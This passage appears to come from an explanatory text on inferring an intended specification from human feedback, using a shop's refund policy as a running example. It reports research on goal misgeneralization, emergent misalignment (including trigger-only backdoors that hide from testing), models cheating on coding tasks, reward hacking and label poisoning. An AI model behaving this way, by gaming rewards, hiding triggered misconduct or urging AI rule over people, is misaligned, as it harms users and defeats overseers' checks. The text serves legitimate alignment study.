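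Checking a rubric only against the comparison it came from is a weak test. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers models that work with images as well as text, generates five candidate rubrics for each comparison and keeps those that support the original choice. A rubric that picked a side at random would pass this check half the time, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of five such rubrics would pass. Testing each principle on all the other comparisons, as Findeis and colleagues do, is a much stronger filter.

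*What's In My Human Feedback?* starts with sparse autoencoders instead of asking a language model for explanations. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal representation of text into separate features, and the method then looks for features that predict people's choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted for most of what could be predicted. This supports the idea that a short list can capture much of a preference dataset, but it doesn't show how people weigh the features.

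### Readable principles and real reasons

The main advantage of written principles is that people can notice and delete bad ones. Findeis and colleagues tested a principle that favours the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons and matched 57% of people's choices. Few people would deliberately put this in a policy, but a reward model trained on the same data could learn it without anyone noticing.

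Xie and colleagues found signs of this benefit in training. They used their rubric-guided judge to label data for training a chatbot, then measured how often the chatbot's answers beat those of a reference model. They took results for other judges from earlier work by Viswanathan and colleagues. With Skywork as the judge, the chatbot won 55.1% of the time, but 50.3% after an adjustment for length and style. With the rubric, which explicitly rewards concise answers, it won 54.2% before the adjustment and 57.0% after.

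A principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. Suppose a clerk always gives refunds to regular customers, who usually return their packages unopened. "Refund unopened packages" would match most of the clerk's decisions, and an owner might well approve it because it sounds like a normal shop policy. An agent following it would then refuse regulars who had opened the package and give refunds to strangers who hadn't. Findeis and colleagues warn that their method can't establish why anyone made a choice, and their software displays this warning with every constitution it generates.

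Clifford and colleagues found rival explanations of the same PRISM data. One model produced principles about relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while another produced principles about inviting further discussion and giving practical advice. The two lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of people's choices on the test set. These scores are too close to favour either list, and each fails to reproduce about a third of the choices.

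Some of the unexplained choices go against every relevant principle. Buyl and colleagues looked at comparisons where at least one of their 21 principles favoured a response and none opposed it. People still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the people who made them had not received the list. They may have had reasons that weren't on it, or GPT-4o may have misjudged which response the principles favoured. Readers can't see these problems if a list of principles is published without its error rate.

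If a shop owner wants to know why a clerk made certain decisions, a misleading principle gives them the wrong answer. It is less of a problem if they want to set future policy, because they can read the principle and decide whether they agree with it. Their approval is new evidence about the intended specification, whatever the clerk's reasons were. But people can agree with a principle and dislike its consequences, so the owner should also see a case where the likely explanations of the clerk's decisions lead to different outcomes, such as a regular customer returning an opened package.

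## Pretrained language models as the source of the prior

A language model that has never seen the shop's records may be able to guess its refund policy from five decisions. Developers *pretrain* such a model by having it predict the next word across a vast amount of text, including return policies, customer complaints and consumer law. This training makes some rules far more probable than others before the owner supplies any examples.

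### The price of a policy in bits

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), so it also assigns a probability to any written policy. A policy with probability p has a description length of log₂(1/p) bits. If the model also predicts where each text ends, the probabilities of all policies add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the weights in the earlier description-length bound, (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

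At ε = δ = 0.05, a policy that takes 200 bits to encode needs about 2,830 examples, and one that takes 20 bits needs about 340. The model would write a given 20-bit policy exactly about once in a million attempts. A 200-bit policy might have 40 tokens at an average of five bits each. If all tokens in a 32,768-token vocabulary were equally likely, the same policy would take 600 bits and need about 8,380 examples.

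No prior can reduce this number to a handful. Even a policy that the model was certain to write would need 60 examples, because a rule that errs on 5% of requests has a 77% chance of matching five random verdicts. Five examples prove very little, so if an agent handles refunds well after seeing them, that's because its prior happens to suit this shop.

The prior does limit the total number of mistakes if the owner checks every decision. By the earlier halving argument, an agent that follows the majority of the policies that still fit the owner's feedback, weighted by the model's probabilities, makes at most 20 mistakes if the owner's policy takes 20 bits to encode under the prior, and at most 200 if it takes 200.

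### Why the prior has to come first

The bound requires each policy's prior weight to be fixed before the labels are seen. Suppose a model reads 60 labelled requests, writes a policy that fits them all, and then assigns that policy a probability near 1 given those labels. Counting this as zero bits makes 60 examples seem enough, but the model could do the same for any set of labels, for instance by writing a policy that lists the 60 requests and their verdicts. The proof divides a single failure probability, δ, among all the policies in proportion to their weights. If the weights are chosen after seeing the labels, these shares can add up to many times δ.

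The owner can still tell the model that the text will be a refund policy for a shoe shop, since this doesn't depend on the labels. The owner can even use some of the labels to shape the prior, as long as those labels don't also count as evidence. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) prove a bound for this case in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. If m of the n examples shape the prior, the bound on the gap between observed and true error shrinks with n − m instead of n.

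### Guarantees for written prompts

A *prompt* is the text that instructs a pretrained model. Choosing one by its score on labelled examples is a form of specification inference, and in practice prompts chosen this way overfit surprisingly little. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a description-length argument. The experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. A search built the descriptions one token at a time, always adding the token that left the fewest errors on the training images. A separate language model, LLaMA-7B, supplied the prior.

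Because the prompts make some training errors, the bound takes a different form from the one above. It adds

√((ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

to the observed error rate, where P is the probability of the prompts under the language model and n is the number of images. The table compares it with a bound that treats all prompts of the same length as equally likely. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of image, CIFAR-100 has 100 and ImageNet has 1,000.

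| Task | Test error | Bound with equal weights | Bound with language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet, hand-written prompts | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 images per class | 13.8% | over 100% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 images per class | 36.7% | over 100% | 63.7% |

The guaranteed bound on error is close to the real error rate when there is plenty of data. It is weak with 20 images per class, but without the language model there would be no guarantee at all. A classifier can still perform well when its bound is weak. On the same 20 images per class of CIFAR-10, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features had a test error of only 3.8%, although its bound was above 100%.

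Akinwande and colleagues also trained prompts on images with some labels flipped at random. Accuracy fell on the training and test images together, so the prompts had not memorized the wrong labels, which a large neural network could have done. This fits the idea that prompts are a fairly small class of rules.

Their bounds require that the training images were not in CLIP's own training data, which outsiders can't check because that data is not public. The same problem would arise in the shop if the language model had been trained on a website containing the owner's old decisions. The bounds also explain why a prompt that works on the training images will work on others, but not why CLIP is capable enough for such a prompt to exist.

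Madras and colleagues tried the approach on prompts for detecting hate speech, with only 150–300 labelled comments. The language model needed 57 bits to encode the hand-written question "Does this input contain hate speech?" with no introduction, and 39 bits after a short introduction saying that a prompt for hate-speech detection would follow. In the error-free bound at ε = 0.05, this 18-bit difference reduces the number of examples required by about 250.

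With the introduction, a search that minimized the bound found "Is this hate speech?", which takes 25 bits to encode. Its bound was 46.8% and its test error was 11.2%. Without the introduction, the best results were a bound of 88.2% and a test error of 14.9%. A search that considered only accuracy found a much longer question, which takes 120 bits. It had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1%. The confidence intervals for all the test results overlap, so the apparent gain in accuracy may be due to chance, but the improvement in the bound is more convincing.

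Longer prompts generally need more examples. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a number of examples roughly proportional to the prompt's length is both necessary and sufficient. They call this the first generalization result for prompting. That overlooks the 2023 bounds, although those didn't include a matching lower bound. *TextReg* (2026) describes how automatic optimization can lengthen a prompt by adding narrow rules that suit particular examples but worsen performance on other kinds of data. For example, a refund prompt might gain a clause about blue sandals bought on a Sunday.

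A prompt can also carry too little information. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. Many severities produce the same report, so the best a model can do is guess the middle of their range. More training data won't remove the remaining error. Similarly, thousands of shop owners with different policies might write "refund reasonable requests", and the model's prior can supply only the most plausible policy or a compromise among them. A particular owner's policy may be neither, in which case the agent needs more examples or a chance to ask.

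### In-context learning as inference

In *in-context learning*, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. An influential early account is *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that every document in the pretraining data has a hidden *concept*, such as the usual layout of a biography. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. If a prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", the model can infer that the concept involves nationalities and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

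In symbols, the probability of an answer is an average over concepts:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, P(concept | prompt) is proportional to the concept's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept. Suppose the refund agent sees five approved requests, all made on Tuesdays and all within 30 days of purchase. "Approve within 30 days" and "approve on Tuesdays" both fit. If the examples are equally probable under both rules, an agent whose pretraining made the deadline rule 1,000 times more probable than the weekday rule will still favour the deadline rule by 1,000 to 1 after seeing them.

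A list of separate examples is an unusual document, since a biography doesn't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still approach the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than these jumps obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned its pretraining distribution perfectly and that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unseen states. It also assumes that the prompt's concept appeared in pretraining, so the problem has to be realizable here too.

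They tested the theory on small models trained on artificial documents with five concepts. Accuracy improved with longer examples and with more of them, up to 64. In-context learning failed when pretraining had covered only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from pretraining. However, the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports research in which transformers, the networks behind most language models, generalized to kinds of function absent from pretraining.

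The order of the examples also mattered, with accuracy varying by 10–40% between arrangements of the same four. The owner's verdicts carry the same information in any order, so exact inference about the refund rule would ignore it. (Exact inference about which document the prompt came from might not.)

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied a stricter test. Suppose the agent predicts a 70% chance that the owner will approve a request. It then generates another labelled request from its own predictions, adds it to the prompt and answers the original question again. The new answer may differ from 70%, but over many repetitions a Bayesian agent's answers must average 70%, because it can't learn anything about the owner from data it invented. In three experiments, they found violations of this requirement, called the *martingale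 property*. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not change with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

A looser version of the account still predicts behaviour very well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave language models up to 128 examples of how a person with a certain personality would answer yes/no questions. They also used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to make a trait more likely. They treated the log odds that the model adopts the personality as the sum of a prior term, which steering changes, and a second term, which examples add to. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged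 over five personalities.

However, their formula counts N examples as only N^(1−α), with α fitted to the data, whereas independent examples should add evidence in proportion to N. This discount matters a lot when the prior is against a rule. Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against, and each unit of evidence multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7). Ordinary Bayesian updating reaches even odds after 7 examples, but it takes 48 if the evidence grows with the square root of N. If steering made the rule ten times more probable before any examples, these numbers would fall to 5 and 22.

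So examples and priors seem to combine roughly according to Bayes' rule, but the deviations are large enough that a model's stated confidence after a few examples is not a valid posterior probability.

### Aligning a model from a few examples

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that a few examples mostly select from what the model already learned in pretraining. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without any preference comparisons. On new prompts, people judged its answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The 1,000 examples contained no long conversations, and the model held them only moderately well. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training data,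 the share of excellent replies in new conversations rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations can't have taught the model much about the world, so it must already have had most of that ability.

*Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh et al., 2024) trains a language model to match one person's writing from fewer than ten demonstrations. Its method, DITTO, has the model write its own answers to the demonstrations' prompts and treats each demonstration as better than all of them. Training on these comparisons produces a new version of the model, whose answers supply more comparisons. Across emails, news articles and blog posts, and in a study with 16 users, DITTO's win rates were on average 19 percentage points higher than those of prompting with the examples, ordinary fine-tuning and other methods that train a model on its own output.

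DITTO needs nobody to compare outputs because it assumes that the person prefers what they wrote. This assumption is reasonable for copying a writing style, but with the clerk's apology letters, DITTO would count every other acceptable letter as worse than the template.

Both experiments measure how much people, or models used in their place, like the answers to new prompts of a broadly familiar kind. A prior can do well on that measure and still lead to the wrong rule for cases the examples don't cover.

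### When the prior picks another rule

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The clearest early cases came from agents that play games. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game where it must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

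In an even simpler example from the same paper, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it tended to choose the gem. The training record gave no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of training levels made the CoinRun failure much rarer. In principle, one such level is enough to rule out "run to the right". At a 2% rate, 149 levels have a 95% chance of including one, but it is hard to know which feature to vary.

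These agents started from random weights. A pretrained model has a far richer prior, so training it on a narrow task can change its behavior broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the assistant did not mention. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including malicious advice and claims that AI should rule over people, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

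Their controls narrow down the cause:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code for similar requests showed no such change, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it.
- Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code stayed aligned when the user had asked for it for a computer security class.
- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so readily, but seldom gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. The insecure-code models mostly still refused such requests.
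- When the training examples had insecure code only if a certain trigger appeared in the request, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

The security-class control is the most informative. The code is the same, so the outcome must change because of what the code implies about the assistant writing it. "Write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit the original 6,000 examples. When the user has an innocent reason for wanting the code, the examples no longer suggest an assistant with bad intentions. The trigger result is more worrying for anyone checking a model, because they would find nothing wrong if they tested it without the trigger.

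In follow-up work in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they asked why training doesn't settle on the narrow rule, "give bad medical advice". To get a model that followed the narrow rule, they had to penalize any change in behaviour on other topics. For the same size of change to the weights, the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one, and it was more robust to random disturbance. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow model drifted back towards general misalignment. This is very direct evidence of a prior over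 rules, although it comes from a few small models and datasets.

In the same year, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside affected models and found features associated with particular personas, including a "toxic persona" feature that strongly predicted the misalignment. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. It makes sense that so few examples are enough if the misalignment comes from the model adopting a different existing persona.

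*Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent the problem by changing what the training data imply. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then leaves it out in deployment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in 2025 on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become misaligned in other ways as a result. Telling the models during training that such cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though they still cheated in over 99% of cases. Like the security class, the instruction provides an innocent explanation for the same behaviour.

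### Measuring the prior

The prior probability of a written policy is easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to every token. But this is a prior over texts rather than behaviours. Many texts describe the same behaviour, and how likely a model is to write "refund damaged items" may differ from how likely it is to refund them.

Rules that exist only in a network's weights are harder to weigh. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a measure called the *local learning coefficient*, written λ. A solution is simple, with a low λ, if many nearby settings of the weights work about as well. In Bayesian learning with n examples, the penalty for a solution is approximately

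n × (average loss) + λ ln n

and the solution with the lower total is more probable. Suppose the intended rule fits slightly better than a simpler, misaligned one, by 0.01 per example, but has a λ that is higher by 50. The simpler rule stays more probable until n is about 54,500. If the two rules fit equally well, the simpler one is always ahead, and every further example of the same kind increases its lead.

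This mechanism would explain results like the failure of narrow misalignment, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present it only as a possibility. The formula describes ideal Bayesian learning with many examples, and gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the solutions that are most probable under it. AISI lists as an open problem whether tracking such measures during pretraining or fine-tuning can predict a sudden change in a model's honesty.

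Developers can already use activation steering and inoculation prompts to shift a prior without measuring it well, but they have to know which unwanted rule to discourage. For example, a developer fine-tuning a model on insecure code in 2024 would not have thought to guard against changes in its answers about whether AI should rule over people.

### Letting people judge the hypotheses

*Imitative generalization*, a proposal that grew out of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, would replace the network's prior with a human one. Suppose every damaged item in the shop's log happened to arrive with the same courier. The rule "refund whatever this courier delivers" would fit the log as well as "refund damaged items", and a network may learn either, though any shopkeeper would reject the first as absurd.

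The method searches for a written hypothesis z that maximizes

ln P(z) + Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Unlike in ordinary training, both terms come from people. The first is how plausible they find z before seeing the log, and the second is how well they predict each verdict yᵢ on request xᵢ using z. In practice, models would learn to imitate these judgements, because the search needs far more of them than people could make. Once the search has found the best z, people use z to label a sample of the new requests, and a second model learns to imitate those labels. If the shop later changes courier, the second model trains on requests from the new courier that people have labelled, so people, rather than the network, decide how the rule carries over.

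Here a hypothesis scores well only if people can use it to predict the verdicts. Asking a model to explain its predictions would be weaker, because the explanation might have little to do with how the model reached them.

One objection is that people are bad at assigning probabilities to long, complicated hypotheses, since a thousand claims that each sound reasonable may be absurd together. Supporters reply that people would have AI help and could adopt the network's prior if they judged it better than their own. That reply depends on people being able to tell when the network's prior is better.

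A more basic difficulty is how to write z down. Some skills are hard to describe in words, and a text that captured everything a large network had learned might be too long to use. One suggestion is to let z be a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do. But the notes can be wrong without affecting how well z fits the data. Someone might label part of the refund network "detects damage" when it detects the courier's logo, and the two always occur together in the old log. People would have to notice from the network's structure that the label was implausible, and nobody yet knows how to make a large network readable enough for that.

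The owner of an ordinary shop doesn't need imitative generalization, because they can read the log and write the policy themselves. The method is meant for problems with more relevant data than any person could absorb, and it remains a research proposal.

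## Wrong labels, missing rules and changed conditions

The bound of 269 labelled requests for 5% error covers lists of at most three conditions. It assumes that the labels are correct, that one of these lists matches the owner's standard (realizability), that the standard and the stream of requests don't change, and that nobody uses what the agent has learned to search for high-scoring outputs. Any of these assumptions can fail in a real shop.

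### Random mistakes in the labels

A tired clerk might mislabel 20% of requests at random by pressing the wrong key. Each wrong label cancels a right one, so 100 labels carry the net weight of 60. If labels flip at rate η, the net evidence is multiplied by 1−2η, while the chance variation stays about as large. That variation averages out only with the square root of the number of labels, so the agent needs about 1/(1−2η)² times as many labels as it would without errors. This is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50% the labels are random, so the agent can't learn from them however many it gets.

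The formula is a rule of thumb. Adapting the earlier calculation to an agent that picks the list with the fewest mismatches gives 1,344 requests at a 20% flip rate, about five times 269.

The shop could have three people judge each request and go with the majority, which would cut the error rate from 20% to about 10%. The agent would then need about 690 requests, but labelling each one three times takes 2,070 labels. It is more efficient for the three people to label different requests. A small number of repeated labels is still useful for estimating how often people make mistakes.

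Learning from comparisons can work even when many labels are randomly wrong. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a larger reward model instead of people. In one version, they sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. Performance still improved with more comparisons along the same kind of curve as with perfect labels, although the curve fit the results slightly less closely. This noise is fairly mild because most of the reversals occur on pairs of nearly equal quality.

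### Mistakes that don't average out

Random labelling errors cancel out because most labels for each kind of request are still correct. But if the clerk has misread the policy and refuses every gift card, most gift card labels are wrong, and more labels from this clerk make the agent more confident in the mistake.

Deliberate errors are even worse. A log might contain 10,000 honest labels, including 500 gift card requests, all approved. If somebody adds 500 fake gift card requests marked "refuse", the log will look the same as if the owner refused gift cards and the approvals were the fakes. Whatever the agent concludes, it will misjudge every gift card request in one of these two situations. Gift cards make up 5% of honest requests, though the fakes are only 4.8% of the log.

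Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first published in 1988, that for nearly every class of rules, a learner can guarantee an error of at most ε only if the share of malicious examples is below ε/(1+ε). More data doesn't raise this limit. If 20% of labels were flipped at random instead, the agent could still reach any accuracy by collecting more labels.

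The usual defence is an audit, in which someone the owner trusts relabels a random sample of the requests. If a misreading affects 3% of labels, a sample of 99 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected label. The audit won't catch the error if the auditor has misread the policy in the same way.

UK AISI's alignment team lists systematic human error as an open problem for its own methods. In the discussion under its research agenda, the team outlines a different approach that assumes people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The system checks whether an adversary who chose those questions could change the final answer, and reports uncertainty if so. The refund agent could do something similar by keeping every list that conflicts with at most a few labels. More lists would remain, so the agent would leave more requests undecided.

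### Labellers with different standards

Labels can also conflict when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three clerks label requests. The first approves any request with a receipt, the second any unopened package, and the third any purchase less than 30 days old. If each request goes to a random clerk, "approve" is the more likely label whenever at least two of the three conditions hold. An agent that can represent this two-of-three rule will learn it from enough labels, although none of the clerks follows it. If all combinations of the three attributes are equally common, each clerk would disagree with a quarter of the agent's decisions.

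Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the same problem for comparisons. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the learner's input, such as the labeller's identity or possibly the day of the week. They prove that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on pooled comparisons of random pairs, ranks options by *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to another.

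Borda count ignores how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose reading about the grant makes 80% of customers worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 10 points. Mentioning it then has an average benefit of 1.2 points, but the chatbot still learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average benefit in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. A labeller who understands the system may also gain by misreporting a preference.

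They tested real reward models on a dataset from Anthropic in which people judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models then compared safe and harmful responses to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with people about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

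| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. The range tends to be wide where the two standards conflict, and cautious scoring uses its lower end. This roughly halved the rate at which the model preferred harmful responses and lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. The improvement depended on the cautious scoring, because the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time when it used the average of the range.

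It is better to record which standard each label follows, where possible. Writing down the clerk's name takes almost no effort. But learning three separate rules can require three sets of 269 labels, and the owner still has to decide which clerk is right.

### When the rule isn't in the class

An agent may be unable to express the rule even when one person labels everything correctly. Suppose the owner refuses opened packages unless the item was a gift, and none of the 30 attributes records whether it was. Opened packages make up 40% of requests, and 30% of those are gifts. If nothing else in the record helps predict which ones are gifts, the agent's best rule is to refuse every opened package, which is wrong for 12% of requests.

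More data makes the agent more confident in this rule but doesn't make the rule more accurate. A rule that ignored whether the package was open would be wrong for 28% of requests. After 100 labels, the two rules have about 12 and 28 mismatches, so the choice is fairly clear. After 10,000, they have about 1,200 and 2,800, and the agent has no reason to doubt the choice. If it assumes that labelling mistakes are random, it will treat the 1,200 approved gifts as the owner's mistakes and keep refusing everyone who returns an opened gift.

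Which wrong rule makes the fewest errors also depends on the season. If gifts rise to 70% of opened packages after Christmas, refusing all opened packages would be wrong for 28% of requests, while the rule the agent rejected would be wrong for only 12%.

The owner can test for a missing attribute by rechecking pairs of requests that have the same 30 answers but different verdicts. If the owner stands by both verdicts, the requests must differ in some way that the answers don't record. If the owner changes one verdict, the original was probably a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues have a statistical version of this test, which estimates the share of variation in people's scores that the recorded features explain. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. A low share suggests that an attribute is missing but doesn't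 identify it.

Once the owner knows what is missing, widening the class of rules takes relatively few extra examples. Suppose the shop starts recording gifts, and the agent considers every rule that approves a request if it satisfies either of two lists of at most three conditions. The bound rises from 269 examples to 468. The greater difficulty is that the old log doesn't show which items were gifts, so somebody has to find out or start a new log.

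*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the agent's model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, the inferred rewards consistently became more accurate as the model of the person improved.

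### When the mix of requests changes

Downloads make up 0.5% of the requests from which the shop draws its labelled examples. A random sample of 269 requests has a 26% chance of containing no downloads. An agent that misjudges every download but nothing else has an error of 0.5%, well within the guarantee. If downloads grow to 20% of requests, its error rises to 20%, even though neither the agent nor the owner's rule has changed.

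Downloads became 40 times more common, so if the agent errs only on downloads, its error rate can grow 40-fold. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% after a change of that size, the agent needs a rate of at most 0.125% beforehand, which takes about 10,750 random examples. If the original stream had contained no downloads, no number of examples from it would be enough.

*Domain-adaptation* bounds describe what an agent needs to carry its accuracy over to new conditions. A well-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*:

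new error ≤ old error + D + λ

Two rules in the class may disagree more often on the new requests than on the old ones, or less often. D is the largest such change for any pair. λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single rule in the class can achieve.

"Approve everything" and "approve everything except downloads" disagree on 0.5% of the old requests and 20% of the new ones, a change of 19.5 percentage points. If nothing else about the mix has changed, no other pair of rules has a bigger change, so D is 19.5%. If the owner's rule is in the class and hasn't changed, λ is zero. The bound is then 0.5% + 19.5% = 20%, which equals the actual error rate on the new requests.

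The shop can estimate D by comparing old and new requests without labelling any of them, but it can't check λ that way. If no rule in the class works under both sets of conditions, as with the gifts after Christmas, only labels from the new conditions will show it.

The mix of cases a reward model evaluates changes whenever it is applied to a system that behaves differently from the one that supplied its training data. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that a learned reward function can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. Their experiments used small simulated control tasks, and the severity of the failure could depend on which runs the training data included. They recommend testing reward functions by retraining, which is demanding because it requires another training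 run.

The shop's most direct remedy is to keep labelling after deployment. An owner who knows that downloads are coming can label a few, whereas a random sample would need 598 requests for a 95% chance of including even one at the old rate. But AISI points out that this kind of *online training* controls only the average error, so a single serious mistake can still get through. It asks whether developers could apply similar methods to the actions a system proposes, before it carries them out. This would slow the shop's refunds.

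### Searching for the highest score

In *best-of-N* selection, a system generates N outputs and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose the refund agent writes letters to customers, 1% of its letters make a false promise, and the reward model mistakenly scores those letters above every honest one. If the agent writes one letter and sends it, the letter has a 1% chance of making a false promise. If it writes 100 letters and sends the highest-scoring one, it sends a false promise whenever at least one of the 100 contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

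| Letters to choose from | Chance of a false promise if 1% contain one | If 0.1% contain one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A reward model can do very well in ordinary testing and still be dangerous to use for picking the best of many outputs. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, and each is used to pick the best of N outputs, the average quality of the selected output differs by at most 1−(1−δ)^N, where quality runs from 0 to 1. A flaw in the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

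The effect of increasing N depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors follow a bell curve, more candidates never hurt. If very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, an extreme score mostly reflects a large error in the output's favour, and choosing from enough candidates ends up no better than choosing at random. If the errors are bell-shaped but larger for bad outputs than for good ones, the highest scores can go to bad outputs, which makes choosing from many candidates worse than choosing at random.

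They looked for these failures in 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 candidate answers per prompt. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, the answers in the top eighth by score were worse than average. One reward model did best with two candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others did best with no selection and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points when they had more candidates to choose from. A combination that did not fail with 32 candidates could still fail with 3,000.

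Training a system against a reward model applies the same pressure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to score responses containing apologies highly. The system being trained learned this and kept apologizing until training collapsed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes, with scores that keep rising after quality has started to fall.

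More comparisons help, but very slowly. Aouad and colleagues measure optimization by K, the divergence between the optimized system's outputs and the original system's, which for best-of-N is about ln N − 1 when N is large. They model true quality as a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain from M comparisons is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, so 500 times as much data buys a 37% higher ceiling. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this ceiling, and in practice it may make things worse.

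In the experiments, the best gain for each amount of data grew in proportion to the square root of ln M, apart from a constant. This curve explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels were perfect. However, the experiments measured divergence from the larger reward model, not from people.

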